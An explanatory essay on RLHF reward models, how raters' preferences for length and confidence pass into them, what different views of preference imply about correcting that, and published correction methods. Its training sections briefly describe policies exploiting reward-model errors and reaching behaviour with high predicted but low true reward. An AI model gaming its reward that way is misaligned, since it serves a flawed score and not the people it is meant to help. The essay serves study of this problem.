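# Correcting reward models for length and confidence: what each view of rater preferences justifies

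## How do raters' preferences become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes RLHF as the predominant method for aligning large language models, which means getting them to behave as people want.

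The method passes raters' tastes on to the policy along with their judgment. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the wordiness of models after RLHF largely to raters' preference for longer answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Throughout, expressed confidence means the certainty an answer conveys, through tone or explicit statement, whether or not the answer is right. Developers can correct for both tastes in several ways, but whether they should depends on how a rater's choice comes to shape the finished policy.

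### Collecting the comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the form of the pipeline that most later accounts follow. The OpenAI researchers hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced a starting policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

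Two raters who saw the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. A customer had usually written the prompt, and the rater had to infer what that customer wanted. OpenAI's instructions also set part of the standard that raters applied. They asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

In an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers were even more open about using their own standard. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparing. They trained the raters to agree with their judgment and kept checking that they did. On a subset of the comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers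 agreed with one another (73%). The raters' recorded preferences therefore reflected some of the developer's standard from the start, as well as their own taste.

### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that a rater picks answer A over answer B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the step that turns strengths into scores: write each strength as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of a score r. The probability then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

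P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.4. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that raters will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.0)), or about 73%. It predicts an even split for a gap of zero and 88% for a gap of 2.0.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The developer fits it by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. For one pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. With the 73% prediction above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so choices that the model rated less probable have a larger effect on the parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure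 as logistic regression on score differences.

A score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states this invariance for the model in general. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to pick a zero point, and they chose the average score of the answers that raters had written themselves.

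The formula also gives the same score gap, 1.0, to two quite different situations. A 73% split can mean that every rater leans mildly towards A, or that 73 raters in 100 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. As Rawat points out, pooling many people's comparisons applies a rule for combining their preferences, whether or not anyone chose that rule, rather than recovering a neutral "human preference".

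### Training the policy

The developer now freezes the reward model and trains the policy against it. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process finds answers that exploit errors in the reward model, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

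Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes, and π₀ is the starting policy. E[r(x, y)] is the average score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so an answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of 2.3β. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL term keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

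This objective has an exact solution, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses to study corrections to reward models. The best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting policy gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 1.0, then at β = 1 the best policy favours the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1, which matches the 73% of raters who preferred it. At β = 0.1, it favours that answer by about 22,000 to 1, even though 27% of raters preferred the other. Actual training stops short of this ideal but moves in the same direction, which is why even a modest lean towards long answers deserves attention.

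Raising β does restrain this, but the KL term penalizes every departure from the starting policy, good or bad. In the *ODIN* experiments, a higher β kept answers from growing too long, but the policy also stayed closer to its starting point and did worse in evaluations against it.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. It keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and score gaps, so the difficulty described below applies to it too.

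### One score, many reasons

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, according to Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They give the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by rewarding redness, and it may well then wrongly score a small red box above a large blue one.

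Length and content can go together in the same way. Imagine that in all the training pairs each useful point takes 100 words, so that an answer with three points runs to 300 words and an answer with two points to 200. One reward function gives 1.0 for each useful point. Another gives 1.0 for each 100 words and ignores the points. On pairs like these the two agree exactly, and no quantity of further pairs of the same kind will separate them. They part company when the policy writes something new:

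| Pair | Gap if the score counts points | Gap if the score counts words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points in 300 words against 2 points in 200 words | +1.0 (73% choose the first) | +1.0 (73% choose the first) |
| 3 points in 150 words against 2 points in 400 words | +1.0 (73% choose the first) | −2.5 (8% choose the first) |

Qualities are rarely so perfectly correlated in real data, but the correlation can still be strong enough to matter. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) observe that answers that are both complete and succinct are scarce. To test the effect of a strong correlation, they simulated a rater who valued truthfulness and following instructions with fixed weights, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training pairs. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs similar to the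 training pairs, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the two qualities diverged. A developer who tested the reward model only on the familiar kind of pair would have seen little sign of the problem.

Policy training makes this problem worse by pushing the policy towards unfamiliar answers. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that optimising a reward that relied on the wrong features drove the policy outside the reward model's training data, to behaviour with high predicted reward and low true reward.

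Better data can show whether length itself affects raters' choices. A developer can collect pairs in which the longer answer has less content, or ask raters for their reasons, as Hwang and colleagues do. But even if the developer learns for certain that length affects raters' choices, it remains an open question why it does.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a rater's choice (the quantity that Bradley–Terry equates with the score gap) as the sum of two parts. The first is the difference in value that the rater would see after full deliberation, multiplied by the rater's actual level of attention. The second is a default pull towards some feature that is easy to notice. A steady default, such as a liking for a familiar format or for brevity, fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, so it becomes part of the learned score.

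On this account, two groups of raters can choose between a short answer and a padded one at the same rate for different reasons. In the first group, careful reading would favour the short answer by 1.0, but length exerts a default pull of 1.5 the other way. The log odds of choosing the short answer are therefore −0.5, and 62% choose the padded one. In the second group, nobody is hurried or careless, and on full reflection the raters value the padded answer more by 0.5, so 62% choose it again. The comparisons are identical, so the fitted reward model is too. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate value, attention and default, regardless of the estimator or the number of labels, so something else is needed. In a data set of perceptual judgments, he found that response times carried information about the size of the gap that single choices did not. For language-model answers,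 a rater's stated reason might help, but either group could write "it was more thorough".

### Where the fixes act

Developers have five main fixes, and these enter the pipeline at different points.

- **New rater guidelines** act on the rater: the developer rewrites the instructions so that, for instance, raters no longer credit an answer for length alone.
- **Fact-checking help** also acts on the rater, by putting evidence about an answer's claims in front of the person who has to judge it.
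- **Extra weight for expert labels** acts on the labels, since a specialist's choice then counts for more than a generalist's when the developer fits the reward model.
- **Separate length and quality scores** act on the reward model, which in the *ODIN* design learns one score that tracks length and another that does not, so that the developer can discard the length score before training the policy.
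- **A length penalty** acts on the policy's training, where the developer subtracts from each answer's reward an amount proportional to its number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Guidelines and fact-checking can change which answer the rater picks. The other fixes don't change the rater's choice, only how much weight it gets or how much reward the policy receives as a result.

A fix that works as its designer intended still needs a justification. If the 62% of raters who chose the padded answer did so in haste, applying a length penalty repairs the training signal, but if they would choose it again after careful reading, applying the same penalty overrules them. The justification depends on what raters' choices are taken to be: measurements of an answer's quality, the standard itself, a stand-in for what better-informed raters would choose, or tastes to be judged against the norms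 of an assistant's role. Which of these views would justify which fix? And which fixes would still be defensible if the preference were genuine, meaning that raters would still hold it without false beliefs, haste or misread instructions?

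## What would make a rater's preference a mistake?

Suppose two raters, Maya and Joan, compare two correct answers to a factual question. One is 150 tokens long. The other is 400 because it adds accurate background that the question did not ask for. Both raters pick the longer answer. Maya picks it because she thinks length shows care, so she trusts it more. She is wrong, because long answers in this data set are no more reliable than short ones. Joan knows that, and picks the longer answer because she enjoys the detail.

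The reward model receives the same label from each of them. Whether either has made a mistake depends on what her choice was supposed to match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could be designed to follow:

- a person's instructions, taken literally
- the intentions behind those instructions
- the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals
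- the preferences that the person would have if rational and informed
- the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them
- values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it

The standard is revealed preferences on the actual-preference view and informed preferences on the informed-preference view. The role-standard view is closest to the "values" item on the list, although it concerns only what an assistant ought to do. The measurement view doesn't match any item, because it is a claim about what ratings are. It leaves open which item determines the quality that raters are measuring.

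### Ratings as measurements

On the measurement view, the task determines how good an answer is, and each rating is a measurement of that quality. Stiennon and colleagues took roughly this approach when they trained raters to judge summaries as the researchers did. A rater whose choice departs from the standard set by the task has misjudged the quality, whatever her reasons.

The view is most convincing where an objective ranking exists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product at different tariffs. Consumers often fail to choose the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated, and the economists accept that this is a mistake because the prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's perceptions. Some ratings are as clear-cut, such as a choice between a right and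 a wrong answer to a sum. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also allow that a single score can represent people's judgment on narrow tasks such as maths homework, where people often know how they want to weigh correctness against verbosity.

On this view, a genuine preference can still be an error. A judge at a village show who is asked which of two loaves is heavier, and points to the one she would rather eat, has answered the question wrongly. Joan has made the same mistake if the developer asked which answer is more accurate. The two are equally accurate, so unbiased raters would split about evenly. If enough raters share Joan's taste, the long answer might win 62% of the comparisons. Hiring ten times as many raters would only make the estimate of that 62% more precise, because averaging removes random error but not a bias that raters share.

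Answers have no equivalent of a price to check a rater's choice against. Infante and colleagues see no objective ranking behind a choice between an apple and a Mars bar, and there may be none behind much of the choice between 150 and 400 tokens. If quality means accuracy alone, the answers tie. If it includes concision, the short one wins, and if it includes completeness, the long one may win, in which case Joan judged quality correctly. A choice is a mistake if it doesn't match the quality that the task set, so somebody has to define that quality first. A developer who calls the length effect an error has already defined it, and needs a separate argument for that definition.

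### Choice itself as the standard

The actual-preference view doesn't need to define quality, because it takes what raters choose as the standard. Gabriel notes that it also has practical advantages, since the data are accessible and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. Its moral appeal is what Thoma (2020) calls the anti-paternalist ideal, the hope that an economist can measure how well people are doing without substituting her own judgment for theirs. On this view neither Maya nor Joan has made a mistake, because a developer has no standard other than their choices by which to correct them.

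But people's choices vary with circumstances that seem irrelevant. Infante and colleagues recount an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students received a coffee mug and named a price for selling it back, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so it is unclear which figure should count as the students' preference. Similarly, a rater may choose the long answer when it appears first on the screen and the short answer when that one appears first.

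*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion that, roughly, ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a rater judges our pair four times, twice with 20 seconds to decide and twice with three minutes, with the order of the answers swapped each time. If she picks the long answer in all four trials, it ranks higher. If she picks it only when she has 20 seconds, the criterion gives no ranking. A developer who follows it never overrules a choice, but may have few rankings to use.

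Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements. The main one, as Infante and colleagues describe it, lets the analyst set aside "suspect" choices, made in conditions that impair a person's ability to attend to information or process it. If the 20-second trials are suspect, dropping them leaves two trials in which the rater chose the short answer, so that answer now ranks higher. The developer has discarded a hasty choice without claiming to know what the rater truly wanted. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later account of the approach, presents this as its advantage over rivals that rely on assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

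Even so, somebody has to decide which conditions are suspect, and raters' choices alone cannot settle that. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such decisions always require a normative judgment from outside the choices. A twenty-second reading is an easy case, but Maya's is harder because she may have read both answers slowly and attentively. It is not obvious that a false belief about length should count as an impairment.

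Gabriel raises a more basic doubt about whether revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, for reasons such as ignorance or addiction. They also adapt their preferences to what they have, so someone who has known only hardship may want little because she has stopped hoping for more. A milder version of this adaptation could affect raters. A rater used to long-winded models might no longer think to want a short, direct answer, and her choices would then partly reflect how earlier models wrote.

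### What the rater would choose if she knew more

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) tried to respect people's own preferences while allowing that some of them are mistaken. He starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for a person can only be that person's own wants and preferences. When people want something that is bad for them, Harsanyi thinks this can only mean that it conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level.

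Harsanyi separates manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

A later paper, Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, uses the terms actual and informed preferences and gives an example. Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A would treat it best and medicine B would do almost nothing, but Ron believes B is better and asks for it. His actual preference is for B, and his informed preference is for A.

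Maya resembles Ron. She wants a reliable answer and takes length as a sign of one, so she may well switch to the short answer once she learns that length doesn't indicate reliability. The same goes for a rater who favours a confident tone because she takes it as a sign of knowledge. But a choice based on a false belief is mistaken only if the person would change it after learning the facts. Harsanyi counts an actual preference as informed whenever it agrees with what the person would prefer on full information. If Maya would still pick the long answer after learning the facts, perhaps because she also enjoys the detail, her choice is not a mistake.

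Joan passes this test, so her taste needs no further defence. Harsanyi mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. Most patients would choose differently, but on the informed-preference view, the standard for each patient is their own considered judgment.

Harsanyi excludes preferences he calls spurious. Some people profess a taste because it seems sophisticated, and may eventually convince themselves that they have it. For example, a rater might pick the denser answer because she feels a serious reader ought to like it. Habits are harder to classify. Harsanyi points out that people make many choices from learned drives, with little deliberation, and that these drives can spread to situations that only resemble the original ones. Someone may resent a stranger because his accent recalls a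 bad teacher. Similarly, a rater whose school rewarded long essays might favour long answers without holding any belief about length that a developer could correct.

The view also requires deciding which facts are relevant, a question Edelman and colleagues raise when they ask what counts as "full information". Maya should presumably learn that length is no sign of reliability. Should she also learn that the customer was reading on a phone, or that the longer answer cost more to generate? Either fact might change her choice.

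### The objection that no inner agent is waiting

Infante and colleagues make a deeper objection. They criticize what they call preference purification, in which an economist treats some of a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, then reconstructs what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning.

They describe a statistical version from medical decision-making. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey as a guide. They proposed using the answers to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and gives extra weight to losses. The doctor would then replace these estimates with the values an unbiased decision-maker would have, and use the corrected model to choose the treatment. A developer who estimates the length effect in raters'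 choices and sets it to zero makes a correction of similar form.

According to Infante and colleagues, such methods assume that each person has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology merely obstructs this agent. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which the staff have displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings and tastes but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control, and ask whether the display would still affect him.

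If the perfect reasoner concludes that fruit is better, he will take the fruit. But he may know every fact about health and enjoyment and still find that nothing determines how to weigh one against the other. He would then feel the same pull as Joe towards whichever item is in front, and Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following it. In that case his choices depend on the display too, and Joe has no hidden preference to uncover.

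A fully informed rater could be in SuperReasoner's position. She knows what the extra 250 tokens contain and how long they take to read, but she may have no settled view of how much reading time the added detail is worth, and so pick whichever answer appears first. If so, there is no fact about which answer she would choose once informed, and a developer who claims to recover her informed preference is choosing for her.

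*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies in defence of purification, arguing for grounding it in structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another. This would remove the need for an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had also criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman, but their reply *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

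The objection is strongest when no belief is false and choices merely shift with presentation. It is much weaker in Maya's case, because the developer can tell her that length is no sign of care and ask her to choose again, rather than model an idealised version of her. Bleichrodt and his colleagues likewise saw value in interviews that invite people to reconsider inconsistent choices, and meant the statistical correction for cases where biases were unavoidable. On the informed-preference view, then, asking raters again gives better evidence than calculating what they would have said.

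### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are the right target at all. They point out that raters usually judge "goodness-of-a-kind", which is how good something is as an example of its kind. For instance, they judge how well an answer follows the user's instructions, rather than how much they like it or whether it is good for the user's life as a whole.

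Ouyang and colleagues described their method as aligning GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such descriptions misstate what the method does. In their view, the raters were applying criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and a model could learn to approximate those criteria from the raters' choices. OpenAI's instructions fit this reading because they told raters which criteria to put first, which would be an odd way to find out what the raters themselves liked.

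Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the criteria for a general-purpose assistant should come from the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, a rater's choice is a mistake if it doesn't fit the norms of that ideal. A good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a person wants. It helps inform hard choices but leaves them to the person, and it respects the values behind a request and the interests of other people.

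One argument for the role-standard view is that norms for assistants do not change with a rater's tastes, while informed preferences can change without becoming better informed. Joan might lose her taste for detail after a year of rating without learning anything new about length. Her earlier and later preferences would then be equally informed, so the informed-preference view gives no reason to train on one rather than the other.

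The weakness of this view is that it doesn't settle which norms apply or who has the authority to set them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they cannot settle the criteria themselves and that society will have to decide them collectively. Gabriel finds that any appeal to values raises the same two problems of which values to use and who has the right to choose them. The ideal of a good assistant also doesn't determine how many tokens a response should have. Respect for the user's time favours 150 for a quick question, while helping the user make an informed decision might favour 400.

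In practice, the developer writes the norms. Under the measurement view, it could treat them as part of the task. The role-standard view is stricter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the standards to negotiate and agree on them, so a developer's dislike of long answers doesn't become a norm of the role just because it appears in the rater guidelines.

### Where the verdicts part

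| View | The choice is a mistake if | Maya, who thinks length shows care | Joan, who enjoys the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | it departs from the quality that the task set | Depends on how the task defines quality | Same verdict as Maya |
| Actual-preference | never; a refined version sets aside choices made under impairment | Not mistaken, unless her false belief counts as an impairment | Not mistaken |
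| Informed-preference | she would choose differently with the relevant facts and time to consider them | Mistaken if the truth about length would change her choice | Not mistaken |
| Role-standard | it departs from the norms for an assistant | Depends on what would serve this user | Same verdict as Maya |

Of the four views, only the informed-preference view clearly gives Maya's reason and Joan's reason different weight. On the measurement and role-standard views, both raters are right or both are wrong, because they made the same choice. On an unrefined actual-preference view, neither is mistaken. Even an excellent study of why raters like long answers would therefore settle whether their preference is a mistake only for someone who holds the informed-preference view. On the measurement view, the answer depends on how the task defines quality, and on the role-standard view, it depends on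 what a good assistant owes its users.

A developer who calls the length effect a "bias" may mean that raters would abandon their preference for longer answers if they knew more, which is an empirical prediction about the raters. Or the developer may mean that the preference departs from a standard, which could be true even if every rater would keep it. Evidence for the second claim does not establish the first. Showing that a preference is genuine also does not settle whether a developer must act on it, since Harsanyi excluded some true preferences, such as sadistic ones, from his measure of social welfare.

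### The rater and the user

A rater's preference can be genuine without being shared by the people who will use the model. A developer can test whether Maya's preference is genuine by correcting her belief, giving her more time, checking that she understood the instructions and then asking again. But it has to compare her choices with users' choices to find out whether they share her preference.

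A preference that rests on a false belief can still predict what users prefer, and a genuine preference can fail to. Maya's choice rests on the false belief that length shows care, but it predicts users' choices well if most of them share that belief. Joan's preference is genuine, but she may be a poor guide to users. The developer pays her to read answers, and she has time to enjoy the background, while the person who asked the question may be reading the answer on a phone in a shop.

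Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgment. Joan likes the long answer, but she might judge, all things considered, that the short one would serve a customer in a hurry better. Her recorded choice does not show whether she was reporting her liking or her judgment.

Preference autonomy does not help Joan here, because it makes her wants the final test only of what is good for her. Anyone who defends the actual-preference or informed-preference view on that ground should look to users' preferences and treat raters' choices as evidence about them. Raters' choices are then measurements of users' preferences after all, and a rater's genuine preference can be an inaccurate measurement.

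Suppose that 62% of raters prefer the long answer to the short one, and would still prefer it on full reflection, but only 40% of users would prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters' choices give the long answer a reward about 0.5 higher than the short one's, while the users' choices would make it about 0.4 lower. Training on the raters' choices would push the policy towards answers that most users like less, even though no rater was wrong about what she preferred.

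## Does the reward model favour length more than its raters do?

A reward model can differ from its raters as well as from the users they represent. If raters slightly favour long answers and the reward model strongly favours them, the difference comes from reward learning. Every view of rater preferences appears to justify removing that difference, including the actual-preference view, since the raters' choices don't show the extra preference for length.

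A reward model can favour length more than its raters do even when their labels are sound, because it can attribute the value of the extra content in longer answers to their length. Suppose raters choose the answer with 100 extra tokens 65% of the time across the training pairs, but only 55% of the time when both answers make the same points. A reward model that scores answers only by their length will predict that raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time, even when the extra tokens are pure padding.

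In log odds, the scale of the score gaps, the raters' 55% preference for the longer answer is 0.20 and the reward model's 65% is 0.62. Deferring to the raters therefore justifies removing 0.42 from the gap for every 100 extra tokens. Removing the full 0.62 would make the reward model predict an even split, which would overrule the raters' preference. In policy training with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy favours the longer answer by about 490 to 1 when the gap is 0.62 and by about 7 to 1 when it is 0.20.

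The case for removing the added effect is a little weaker on the other three views. If raters skim and undervalue useful detail, an accidental push towards length could bring the scores closer to an answer's real quality, to what informed raters would choose, or to what a good assistant would write. But these views use raters' choices as a guide to something else, and the added effect is an accident of fitting, not part of those choices. On all three views, a developer should remove it unless they have independent evidence that raters undervalue length.

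### Raters and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for added effects by giving the same pairs of answers to people and to reward models. For length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer, then rewrote the longer version to be shorter. The researchers paired the two rewrites so that any quirks of rewriting would affect both sides. Three people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies, judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models scored the same pairs.

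The raters chose the longer, padded version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. The raters' figure is 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers set aside ties and split votes. Sampling error could move it by about ten points either way, which is much less than the 26-point gap.

The researchers ran similar tests on list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Across all five features, including length, the average correlation with the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. These averages don't describe length alone, and the pattern varied by feature. Reward models chose list-formatted answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers somewhat less often.

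The Prolific raters did not label the reward models' training data, so part of the gap could reflect a difference between two groups of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found about the same correlation between length and choice as among the Prolific raters. This makes a difference between the groups a less likely explanation for the gap on length.

A bigger worry is that the rewrites may have changed more than length. The researchers told GPT-4o to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, but in their example, a ten-word sentence about exercise becomes a sentence of about 40 words that includes the phrase "muscular fortification". Raters who rejected that rewrite may have objected to the prose as much as to the length. The 33.7% therefore measures how people react to padding, and is weak evidence about Joan, who enjoys accurate background.

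### Longer answers in ordinary preference data

When length varies naturally, raters often choose the longer answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used Anthropic's HH data, a widely used set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The researchers' reported accuracies imply that an ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of pairs, and one built on Gemma2-9B in about 69%. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report that individual surface features have only weak effects in the same data, though combinations of them influence what a reward model learns.

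Some of the apparent amplification from 58% to 65% could come from the way preferences are counted. Whichever answer the reward model scores higher counts as its choice, however small the gap. If raters chose the longer answer 55% of the time on every pair, a perfect reward model would score the longer answer higher on 100% of pairs. A fairer test would compare the raters' 58% with the average probability that the reward model assigns to the longer answer. Counting cannot so easily explain the Prolific result, where most raters preferred the shorter version but the reward models mostly scored the longer one higher.

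The raters' two figures, 58% and 33.7%, are compatible. A longer answer in ordinary data may tell the reader more, while a padded one mostly takes longer to read. Raters can like extra content and still dislike padding, so a developer who wants to match "the raters' length effect" has to specify which kind of extra length they mean.

### Training against padded answers

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, adding artificial training pairs that show what should happen when one feature changes. For length, they had GPT-4o lengthen the answer that raters had rejected in an existing pair, then labelled the answer raters had preferred as better than the lengthened one. They made 1,000 of these pairs and trained the reward models further on them.

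No rater compared the winner with the padded loser. The label is based on the assumption that an answer that lost before padding would still lose after it. That is a reasonable guess if the raters mostly dislike padding. But every added pair trains the reward model to score length lower, and nothing in the procedure stops this once the model favours length only as much as the raters do.

After this training, the reward models scored the longer version higher in about 45% of pairs, down from 60.1% and closer to the raters' 33.7%. The average gap between the raters' and reward models' rates across the five features fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the majority of raters, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

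For length alone, miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The reward models chose padded answers less often, but it is unclear whether they agreed with raters more often on individual pairs. If every changed verdict moved to the shorter answer, a 15-point drop in how often the models chose the longer answer and a 3.4-point gain in agreement would mean that roughly nine verdicts in every 100 were corrected and six were made wrong.

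The same training lowered agreement with raters on list formatting, which the reward models had initially favoured about as much as raters did, and on flattery, which they had initially favoured less than raters did. The researchers attribute both results to overcorrection. The changes are small enough to be chance, but they are consistent with a method that pushes in one direction regardless of where the reward model starts.

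### Fitting the length curve

Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and estimates how the reward model's scores vary with length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They collect a batch of scored answers and estimate the average score at each length, using a local regression that gives more weight to answers of similar length. They then subtract the resulting curve from the scores. If the curve is at 1.0 for 200 tokens and 1.6 for 300, the correction lowers a 300-token answer's score by 0.6 relative to a 200-token answer's.

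The method needs no new labels or training, and calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. With a small length penalty added, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points.

FiMi-RM, Zhao and colleagues' method, also fits a curve, but it trains the length effect out of the reward model instead of subtracting it afterwards. A small neural network learns to predict the reward from length alone. In their experiments, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token would fit this curve badly, because the penalty would keep growing with length after the reward had levelled off.

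The reward model then trains both to predict the raters' choices and to keep its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Training alternates between the reward model and the curve every eight steps, so that the curve tracks whatever length effect remains. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. When the researchers used the corrected reward model to label comparisons for direct preference optimisation, the resulting policy's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. Its win rate against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

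### Zero, or the raters' own effect?

Both methods are designed to bring the correlation to zero. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero, whatever their lengths. On that assumption, long answers are no better than short ones overall, and everything in the fitted curve is error. But if the longer answers in a batch are better because they are more complete, the curve includes some of their quality, and subtracting the curve removes that quality from the reward.

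Zhao and colleagues themselves note that the right correlation may not be zero, since people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and some users explicitly ask for longer answers. Their corrected reward models still ended up close to the raters, probably because they were trained to predict the raters' choices. By the same arithmetic as before, the Qwen version scores the longer answer higher in about 57% of pairs and the Gemma version in about 54%, compared with 58% for the raters.

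On the measurement view, the target for length's effect on the score should be zero when length doesn't affect the quality defined by the task. On the actual-preference view, it should be zero only if raters themselves are indifferent to length. Either view can give the higher target, as these invented cases show. Each change applies to the score gap between a longer answer and a shorter one.

| Case | Raters choose the longer answer | Reward model predicts | Change if the target is zero | Change if the target is the raters |
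|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mildly like length | 55% | 65% | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| Raters dislike padding | 34% | 60% | −0.41 | −1.07 |
| Reward model penalises length | 55% | 45% | +0.20 | +0.40 |

If the goal is to defer to raters, aiming for zero length preference in the reward model removes too much when raters mildly like length. It removes far too little when they dislike padding, because they would reject an even split between longer and shorter responses.

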